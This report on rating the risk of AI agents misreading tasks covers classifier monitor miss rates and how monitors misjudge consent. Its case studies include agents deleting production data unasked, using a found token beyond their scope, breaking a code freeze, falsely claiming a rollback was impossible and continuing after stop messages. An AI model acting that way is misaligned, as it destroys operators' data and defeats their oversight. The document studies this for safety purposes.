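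They also acknowledge that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor either overwhelms people with alerts or misses serious failures. A later report from Partnership on AI found that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records that organisations need to monitor agents. Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that limiting permissions cannot fully replace monitoring, because restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted.

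Claude Code's auto mode is a detector with published error rates. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check. A second language model, the classifier, reviews riskier actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway it towards a bad decision. It also doesn't read the output of the agent's tools, which might contain instructions hidden by an attacker. The classifier's fast first stage outputs only yes or no and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about the actions the first has flagged.

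Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these rates:

| | False alarms (10,000 real actions by employees' agents) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, so the middle column is the closest to a specification error. The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more of these actions through. The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

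The low false-alarm rate still matters because dangerous actions are rare. If 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, the full classifier catches about 8 of them and wrongly blocks about 40 harmless ones. The first stage alone would catch 9 and wrongly block about 850. In auto mode, a false alarm usually disrupts little because the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

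In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier can therefore misinterpret a request in the same way as the agent. In the storage example, it would receive a request to remove unused storage and a command to delete a volume, but no tool output showing that other teams attach that volume every week.

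Claude Code's auto mode seems to have much more trouble with deliberately ambiguous tasks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. The account is second-hand, and the test covered 253 actions. Its tasks were designed to find the classifier's weak points, so the 81% does not describe ordinary use, but it is a useful warning for operators who give vague instructions.

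The classifier still did far better than the 1,053 testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. In the loss model, where a misreading by the fast agent costs $5,000, the testers' 86.4% miss rate gives an expected loss of $4,320 per dangerous command, and the classifier's 11% gives $550.

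Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the sessions and people who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is compatible with the experiment if such reviews are rare and careful, because someone who checks two commands a day can check each one more carefully than a tester facing a fiftieth prompt. But users have to choose manual review, since by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

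### When a stop comes too late or does harm

When the harm comes from a single irreversible action, such as a payment or a sent message, the operator has to stop the agent before that action takes effect, because even a fast stop afterward does not help. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who stopped a web agent in advance to avoid an unrecoverable mistake, particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of errors. People without that experience may not know when to step in.

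A system can give operators the time they lack by delaying the effect of an action. If a deletion becomes final only after an hour, and the alert arrives at the start of that hour, even the novice in the first example, who needed about 15 minutes, can cancel it. The delay causes few problems for storage clean-up, but it would be unworkable for an agent that has to answer customers immediately.

The stop command can also fail. In one incident an inbox agent kept running after it was sent messages telling it to stop, and in another an agent deleted a database in nine seconds. Perez points out that stopping an agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere, for example in a second agent it started. Two language models coded incidents of AI harm for his study and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he retained. In incidents with agentic systems where a stop was possible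 but absent, people mostly lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority. A stop that prevents all harm leaves no incident to record, so the 80% is not the failure rate of attempts to stop a system.

Even a successful stop can cause harm. Perez notes that an escalator that halts abruptly can injure its riders. Bainbridge gives the example of an aircraft, which a pilot has to stabilise because it cannot simply shut down in the air. Stopping a software agent can also cause harm. Suppose an agent moves customer records in batches of 500, removing each batch from the old database before writing it to the new one. If the operator stops it between the two steps, 500 records are in neither database. Letting the agent finish the batch avoids this but adds to the stopping time.

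The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez objects that such rules rarely define a safe state. For the customer records, a safe state could mean finishing the current batch and starting no more. If the agent is writing the wrong data, however, finishing the batch could add as many as 500 more errors, so it is safer to stop at once and restore the missing records from a backup. A novice who knows only where the stop button is can't tell which option is safer.

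## Usage records: how often agents act widely, unattended or irreversibly

A likelihood rating needs a base rate of exposure, which is how often the agent takes the kind of action in which a misreading would do damage. If an agent picks the wrong target in one deletion out of 1,000, the operator can expect one wrong deletion in 200 years when the agent makes five deletions a year, and 20 wrong deletions a year when it makes 20,000.

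AI companies and software registries keep records of what agents do and which tools developers install. These records can be used to count deletions, but they rarely show which deletions were wrong.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most direct figures. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build software on Claude. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. Claude read each call in context and scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant the agent was following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy meant it was operating independently.

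Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

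The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. People who are involved can also miss errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions that reached a permission prompt. If people reviewed 73% of all overreaching actions and approved the same share, they would stop about 44% of the total.

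Irreversibility is hard to judge from a single call. In the storage example, the command that deletes the shared volume looks the same in setting B, where the volume can be restored from a snapshot, and in setting C, where it can't be recovered. Claude could tell the difference only if the context mentioned the snapshots.

The risk scores also need careful reading. Anthropic published the average for each group of similar calls. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk, and trading cryptocurrency averaged 2.2, with an autonomy score of 7.7. An average can hide a single high-risk call. For example, 99 calls with a risk of 2 and one with a risk of 10 average 2.08. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements. It cannot tell whether a trade took place, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

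The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that edits 500 files counts 500 times as much as one that sends a single letter, and software engineering supplied nearly half of the calls. Developers can usually undo a file edit, so 0.8% is probably too low for an organisation whose agents mainly send messages or payments.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

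Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures are from before auto mode became the default, so they probably understate how many sessions now run without a person approving each step.

The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which an inexpert operator could not have done. Someone who doesn't know how the other teams use the shared volume, for example, has no correction to offer. Anyone can notice that the agent is slow or has stopped responding, which falls in the second most common category, at 17%. A rater should therefore not assume that a novice will intervene as usefully as these users did. The number of sessions doesn't measure expertise in the task, since someone can use Claude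 Code for a year and still know little about storage.

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, and leave little time for supervision or damage. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. If an agent misreads the task in the first minute of a 45-minute turn and nobody interrupts, it can act on the misreading for the remaining 44 minutes.

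An agent can also limit its exposure to specification errors by asking for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. By contrast, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupted 4.5%, in a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions. These developers chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical, but outsiders can check the data, unlike Anthropic's logs.

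Baumann and colleagues also found that users pushed back after 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted. A correction made after a turn cannot undo a sent email or a permanent deletion.

### From single actions to whole tasks

Operators usually delegate tasks, not single calls. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and each call is independent of the others, the chance that a task of 100 calls includes at least one is:

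1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Tasks of that length do occur. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four prompts, averaging about ten actions each. By the same formula, a session of 40 actions would have a 27% chance of including an irreversible one. About 2% of sessions averaged over 100 actions per prompt.

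Neither assumption holds. The rate of 0.8% is an average across different kinds of task. An agent that edits code in an isolated copy may never do anything irreversible, while an agent that answers customers takes an irreversible action with every email it sends. The calls are not independent either, because an agent that has emailed one customer may be working through a list. The table shows four ways 800 irreversible calls could be spread over 1,000 tasks of 100 calls each, all with the same overall rate of 0.8%.

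| Spread of the irreversible calls | Tasks with at least one | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one in a task | 800 | 80% |
| Independent, with the same rate everywhere | About 550 | 55% |
| 40 in each affected task | 20 | 2% |
| All 100 calls in each affected task | 8 | 0.8% |

Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API calls into sessions, so its data do not show which row is closest to reality. The difference between the rows affects severity as well as likelihood. In the third row, few tasks involve irreversible actions, but a misreading in one of them could cause 40 irreversible actions at once. An organisation that keeps its own logs can count the tasks that included at least one irreversible action instead of using the formula.

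The operator's expertise also affects exposure. In Anthropic's later study, a novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about 12. But novices were less able to rescue a session that ran into trouble. Of their troubled sessions, 19% ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Claude rated expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly may have made its user look less expert.

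Across all sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. An operator can therefore set the goal and leave the agent to choose what to act on. The work also moved closer to live systems, as deploying, configuring and running software grew from 14% of sessions in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026.

### Tools that read and tools that change things

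An agent's tools show what it could do, even when there is no log of its actions. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to data and software. Each tool comes in a package called a server, which may contain several tools.

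Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools by their direct effect. Fourteen people with advanced degrees each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

| Type of tool | What it does | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads data, for example by searching the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Analyses data or plans a task | 13.4% | 3.3% |
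| Action | Changes something, for example by editing a file or sending money | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of these let agents act. These tools make it harder to limit in advance what an agent can do, because permission to click in a browser covers both reading a page and paying a bill.

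Most action tools supported work of medium consequence, such as running computer systems. Finance had more high-stakes tools than expected from the overall pattern. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads don't show how often a server is used, however, because a developer may install it and never run it, or install it once and run it thousands of times. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a calendar server has one tool that reads appointments and three that change them, 75% of its counted uses are actions, even if agents only use the tool that reads.

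Stein did not classify tools by reversibility, so a file edit and a cryptocurrency transfer both count as actions. This is one reason action tools can make up 65% of downloads while only 0.8% of calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. The trend in downloads is evidence that agents can change more things, but it doesn't show that the share of permanent changes has grown.

### More agents for each person

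Later data from OpenAI show how much work one person may have to supervise. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed how people used Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

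OpenAI's own employees used agents much more heavily. In the week before 11 June 2026, 28.6% of those who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point. The median employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours on 11 June, but at the 99th percentile they worked for about 71 hours in an average day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, which is more than anyone can watch as it happens. These employees have no usage limits and know the tools unusually well, so Johnston and colleagues present their usage as a sign of how agents may be used in future, not of how a typical company uses them. Running time is also a poor measure of danger, because an agent can spend hours reading files.

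Shared instructions can also make many agents skip the same check. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million skills, which are reusable instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. About one in 17 contained a line that reduced human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without asking the user. In a hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of these lines applied unconditionally. Among skills with the same amount of language about oversight, those that ran shell commands, installed packages or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing one of these lines.

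Copying spreads these lines widely. Of the families of near-identical skills that contained them, 2.4% accounted for half of all the copies. If 1,000 operators load the same skill, their agents may all skip the confirmation that would have exposed a misreading. A rater who treats the 1,000 deployments as independent would then underestimate the chance of many losses at once.

The count of one in 17 is approximate. In a test on 400 hand-labelled lines, Sanko and Tian's automatic detector found 61% of the lines that loosened oversight, and 30% of the lines it flagged did not loosen it. Sanko and Tian also counted files on GitHub, not how often agents loaded them. But agents do use skills often. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code invoked a skill in 28% of sessions, and Johnston and colleagues found that the weekly share of Codex users who invoked a skill rose from 5.4% in March 2026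 to 26.6% in June.

### Matching exposure with errors

None of these counts shows whether an irreversible or unattended action was a mistake. Figures from Tang and colleagues' study of coding sessions imply that agents misread intent about 21 times per 100 sessions and went beyond the stated scope on their own initiative about eight times. These figures include only errors that a developer objected to in the chat, and a session can contain several.

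Violations of an explicit constraint made up 49% of episodes in command-line sessions and 32% in code editors. Damage in command-line sessions also extended more often beyond the immediate task to the project or outside systems. The overall error rate fell over time, but constraint violations and false reports of the agent's own progress made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

A rater can multiply these error rates by the share of irreversible actions only if the two are unrelated. Suppose an agent misreads 20 of 100 tasks and takes an irreversible action in 10. If the two are unrelated, about two tasks will contain both. But if the misreadings cause the irreversible actions, as when an agent deletes volumes because it interprets "unused" too broadly, all 10 could contain both. To find out which is closer, an operator can review each irreversible action in the log and record whether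 anyone had wanted it.

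## Incident reports: what decided the size of the damage

Incident reports begin with an action that someone has already recognised as unwanted, so they can show how one error grew into a loss. Of the six main cases below, five involve AI agents and one involves a trading system from 2012. In each case it matters whether the agent misread its instruction or made a false assumption about the system, because clearer wording can prevent a misreading, while a false assumption usually needs tighter permissions or a check before the action.

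### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, three days to recover

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with a single request to Railway, which hosted it.

The founder, Crane, published his own account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for an access token that would authorize the deletion and found one in an unrelated file.

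Accounts of the instruction differ. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* says the team asked the agent to resolve a minor staging issue, which is close to Crane's version. Java Companion's *How Claude Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds* describes the task as a database migration that the agent took as an order to clear the environment. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. Crane did not quote the instruction, so the agent could have misread it, but he describes an unrequested step based on a false assumption.

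When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A model writes such an explanation after the action, and it may not match what caused the action. The request is firmer evidence, because Crane and Railway both published it. Crane would probably have lost little if the deletion had stayed within staging, so most of the damage came from the false assumption.

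The agent could do much more than Crane realised. He had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. A deletion through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while one through its API took effect at once.

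Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. The backups Crane could see had disappeared with the volume, so he restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

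Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April confirming this, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data again. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the recovery took about an hour and used separate disaster backups. That hour can only cover the restoration itself, because Crane was still waiting more than 30 hours after the deletion.

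In the end the main losses were the interruption and the emergency work, and their size depended on how long the data stayed unavailable. The incident would count as minor if rated by permanent data loss, which would make little sense to a rental business with customers at the counter and no access to its bookings.

### Deleted files and a faulty clean-up

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had told the agent to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last required the agent to replace an old test copy of the project.

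The old copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the agent wrote a clean-up script that would not follow symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. The script still followed junctions, so it deleted the originals.

The agent had apparently understood the instruction but made a false assumption about the file system. If its script had worked as planned, the developer would have been satisfied, so by the test in the first section this was not a specification error. A report that mentioned only the deleted originals would make it look like one.

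The script removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 were meant to be removed. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that this took 103 seconds, which is about 540 files a second. At a steady pace, the script would have removed about 21,600 files even if someone had stopped it after 40 seconds.

The loss was large because the script reached the live project and the damage couldn't be undone from the project's history. The junctions let the script reach from the test copy into the live project, which also stored that history. Git, the tool that kept the history, could still list 7,221 file paths but could no longer restore their contents. Commenters blamed the developer for not keeping a remote copy. The developer has since deleted the Reddit post, so outsiders can't easily check the details or find out how much was recovered.

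An experienced developer had a similar loss while trying to make clean-up safer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot's agent tested whether a script would refuse to delete his home directory. The script correctly identified the directory as dangerous to delete, but the test's clean-up step reused the variable holding the directory's name and deleted the directory. Guillemot noticed and stopped the process, but not in time. He rebuilt most of the data from version histories, session logs and other records. His expertise probably helped him more in recovering the data than in preventing the deletion.

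### A live database in a field for disposable ones

In the next case, which the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page dates to 28 July 2026, a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the agent had permission to study the code, run commands, and fix problems with the database's structure and content.

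The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure. One of its commands compares two versions of the structure using a scratch copy called a "shadow" database. According to Prisma, the tool wipes this copy at the start of every run without requiring confirmation. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address, so the tool emptied all 22 production tables.

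Antipov says the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The agent may instead have put the right address in the wrong field, and the published accounts do not show which happened. In either case, it did not misread the request to fix the database. A reviewer would have had difficulty catching the mistake, because the command's name, "migrate diff", suggests a comparison that changes nothing.

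The tables turned up empty ten minutes into the developer's session, and headlines reported this as the time the agent took to destroy the database. The command itself may have taken only seconds, and nobody had time to intervene.

The agent reached an entire production database, as in the PocketOS case, but the loss was much smaller because each item was worth less (a lower v in the loss formula). Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования* reports that the site had almost no users. The developer restored 96 pages, and only 21 had no backup. A program had generated those 21 and could recreate them in minutes.

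The developer also said that Claude had analysed the project and then proposed the prompt that led to the deletion. If so, the prompt's wording is weak evidence of what the operator wanted, since the operator may have accepted the prompt without understanding everything it allowed.

A false assumption can also come from the people who set the task. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. When the stated scope of a test is wrong, an agent can follow its instructions correctly and still harm outsiders.

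### Instructions that did not hold

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing in the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The case is best classed as a violation of an explicit constraint, because the instruction to observe the freeze was plain and the agent later acknowledged breaking it. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. If the empty results did prompt the deletion, a false assumption that something was wrong may have contributed, but the only evidence for this is the agent's own explanation. The freeze existed only as an instruction, so the agent could still write to the live database.

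Rolling the database back limited the loss. According to HackerNoon's *An AI Model Wiped a Production Database*, the agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, which was untrue. A novice who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, or waited until the backup expired. How much data is recovered can therefore depend on whether the operator knows enough to doubt the agent's report.

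OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. It seems to have lost that instruction partway through the task, and it started deleting emails. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and halted it there.

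According to Yue, her inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost her condition in the process. She had tested the same workflow on an inbox too small to cause this. If she is right, the agent was working from an incomplete copy of the request and did not misread the instruction or misjudge the inbox.

The number of emails Yue's agent deleted depended on how long it took her to stop it. She quickly noticed the error, understood it and decided to act, but the control that worked was on a different device. An agent has to process a message asking it to stop like any other instruction, whereas ending the program halts it whether or not it has understood. Mail services often keep deleted messages for some weeks, so the permanent harm may have been small.

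### Knight Capital: a loss that grew by the minute

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. No AI was involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight was installing new software on eight servers to handle orders from small investors. A technician missed one server, which still held a trading function the firm had stopped using years earlier. The new orders reused a setting that had once switched this function on. The old function was supposed to send orders to the market until it had bought or sold the requested number of shares, but an earlier change had disconnected it from the part of the system that counted them, so it kept sending orders after reaching that number.

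The faulty server produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. The fault was the firm's false assumption that all eight servers ran the same software.

The SEC found that Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Once trading began, staff could see that something was wrong but could not find the source. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function there too.

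Assuming a steady rate of loss, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so halting the system after five minutes would have kept the loss near $51 million. Knight could not simply undo its trades, because other investors were on the other side of them. A clear alarm and a practised way to disconnect the system from the market would have prevented far more damage at Knight than at PocketOS, where one request did all the damage.

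### The cases side by side

| Case | Action space | Speed | Reach | Irreversibility | Operator expertise | Stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Whole hosting account, through a token the agent found | One request, nine seconds | Production database and visible backups | No undo for the operator; host recovered the data by the third day | Founder of a software company, unaware of the token's powers | No chance to stop it |
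| 48,000 files | Commands on the developer's computer | About 540 files a second | 48,218 live files and the project's history | High, with the local history gone and no remote copy | Developer | Script finished in 103 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5 | Code, commands and live database | One command | 22 tables | Low, since backups or regeneration replaced most content | Developer using a prompt the model proposed | No chance to stop it |
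| OpenClaw | Deleting email | Faster than the owner could reach the computer | One inbox | Unclear | AI researcher | Until she reached the computer |
| Replit | Live database, despite the freeze | Seconds, by the agent's account | Data on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Low, since a rollback was possible | Investor testing the product | Noticed afterwards |
| Knight Capital | Sending orders to the stock market | About 1,500 trades a second | 154 stocks | High, since the trades bound other parties | Professional staff | About 45 minutes |

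The size of the loss did not correspond to the operator's expertise. Knight's professionals lost the most, and the owner of the OpenClaw agent was a specialist in making AI do what people intend. Both had the right general knowledge, but Knight's staff did not know which server was faulty, and the OpenClaw owner had no stop control within reach. A severity rating that records only "expert operator" would leave out these gaps.

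The number of affected items is also a poor guide to the size of the damage. The clean-up script deleted tens of thousands of files and the PocketOS agent deleted one volume, but that volume held records that many other businesses needed that weekend.

### Was it the agent or the infrastructure?

A common objection is that permissions and backups caused these losses and the agent only triggered them. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* calls the poorly supervised agent only one part of the PocketOS disaster. Crane largely agreed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* quotes his phrase "systemic failures". The remedies he listed are mostly confirmation steps, narrower tokens and separate backups.

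The best evidence for the objection comes from another Railway customer. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* having used the same Railway function to delete the wrong volume, which held production data. The post mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. So a person's ordinary mistake could apparently cause the same loss, and Railway knew of the danger before an agent's deletion made it widely known.

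Some operators also blame their own safety practices. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the teaching platform DataTalksClub, let Claude Code operate Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure. Claude Code wiped two and a half years of student submissions, along with the automatic snapshots. Grigorev says in Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database, Indian-origin peer slams ‘childish’ prompt* that he had relied on backups he hadn't fully tested and had delegated the step that served as his last safety check. Amazon, which hosted the database, helped him recover it.

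Abdelwahab puts more weight on the agent. He argues that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent acts on an interpretation of the task that can drift. Railway has an interest in that view, just as Crane, who had contacted lawyers, had an interest in blaming his suppliers. But Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface could now be undone for 48 hours, so the company evidently accepted that its design had contributed.

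The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. In the loss model, infrastructure mostly determines reach and the recoverable share, while the agent affects how often errors occur and how fast they spread. Suppose one wrong deletion costs $50,000. A person who makes 100 deletions a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong has an expected annual loss of $5,000. An agent that gets only one in 5,000 wrong but makes 10,000 deletions a year has an expected annual loss of $100,000. An undo period that recovers 98% of the cost would reduce those losses to $100 and $2,000, so the agent's would still be 20 times the person's. For the agent, the undo period would save $98,000 a year, slightly more than the $95,000 saved by replacing it with the person and having no undo period.

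The objection is therefore mostly right about severity, as in the invented storage example, but less convincing about likelihood. Crane's token had sat in a file without causing trouble until an agent searched for credentials to carry out a step nobody had requested. An agent that uses whatever permissions it can find may do damage with one that was safe when a person used it only for its intended purpose.

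SecureWorld draws the stronger conclusion that written rules are useless on their own: "A prompt asks; architecture enforces." The agents at PocketOS and Replit both broke a written rule, so such rules can't guarantee how an agent will behave. But these cases can't show that the rules have no effect, because the news doesn't cover agents that obey their rules and leave the database alone.

### Why these cases cannot give a frequency

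Nobody knows how many times agents did the same kinds of task without trouble, so we cannot calculate an incident rate from these cases. The usage records in the previous section give some base rates for risky actions, but we cannot match them to these incidents.

Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported either. A company may keep a loss quiet to protect its reputation, and a developer who restores a file in a minute has little reason to write about it. Sutter wrote in *Poll* that he regularly hears from people across companies and industries about agents that deleted production data or acted after being told not to. That suggests public cases are only part of the total, but informal reports can't show how large a part.

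Publicity also distorts the apparent mix of outcomes. Suppose agents make 1,000 wrong deletions in a year and ten of them are disasters. If victims publicise half of the disasters and one in 100 of the others, the public record will contain five disasters and about ten lesser incidents. A reader would conclude that a third of wrong deletions are disastrous, when the true share is 1%.

Fast incidents are probably overrepresented for the same reason. "Nine seconds" and "103 seconds" make good headlines, while an agent that slowly fills a database with wrong values may go unnoticed for months. These cases therefore can't establish that most serious losses happen quickly.

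These incident reports also cannot be used to rank suppliers. Claude was the model in most of the agent cases here, but it is also widely used for coding, and a fair comparison would need the number of tasks each model had done with similar permissions. In a forum thread titled *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user says they asked OpenAI's agent to delete unnecessary files from a project folder and it began deleting files across the whole drive. The user noticed only when error messages appeared about files the agent was not allowed to touch.

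Counts of entries in an incident database can be misleading, because several reports can describe one event and an early entry may record a loss that someone later reverses. The OECD's entry on PocketOS, dated 27 April, lists significant data loss, though Crane announced that same day that the data was back. An agent's written apology also attracts attention, so coverage favours incidents in which the agent noticed its own mistake. Coverage of the two deletions on Railway was uneven too. Crane's post drew reporters within days, while antjanlaban's request for help received one reply from an employee, and an automated message later closed the thread.

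## Severity and likelihood scales from safety engineering

Incident reports cannot show how often agents fail, but safety engineers often have to rate hazards that have not yet caused accidents. Three of their methods are failure mode and effects analysis, the US military's MIL-STD-882E and the car industry's ISO 26262. Each can account for an operator who is slower or less expert than the machine, but does so in a different part of its method.

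This rating of the storage example uses invented figures. The agent misreads "unused" in one of every 50 clean-up tasks, and the shared volume is worth $5,000. In setting A, no copy of the volume exists, and the expert refuses 96% of the wrong deletions. In setting B, restoring the volume and rerunning the weekly job costs $150. In setting C, the agent also deletes four other volumes of the same value, for a total loss of $25,000. The expected loss per task is $4 in A, $3 in B and $500 in C.

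### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the oldest of the three. The US Department of Defense coined the term in 1949, according to an editor's note in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018). A team lists the ways in which a part or a process can fail and gives each one three ratings from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Severity is how serious the effect is, occurrence is how often the cause arises, and detection is how likely the existing checks are to miss it. Traditionally, the team multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000 and works first on the failures with the highest numbers.

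| Setting | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
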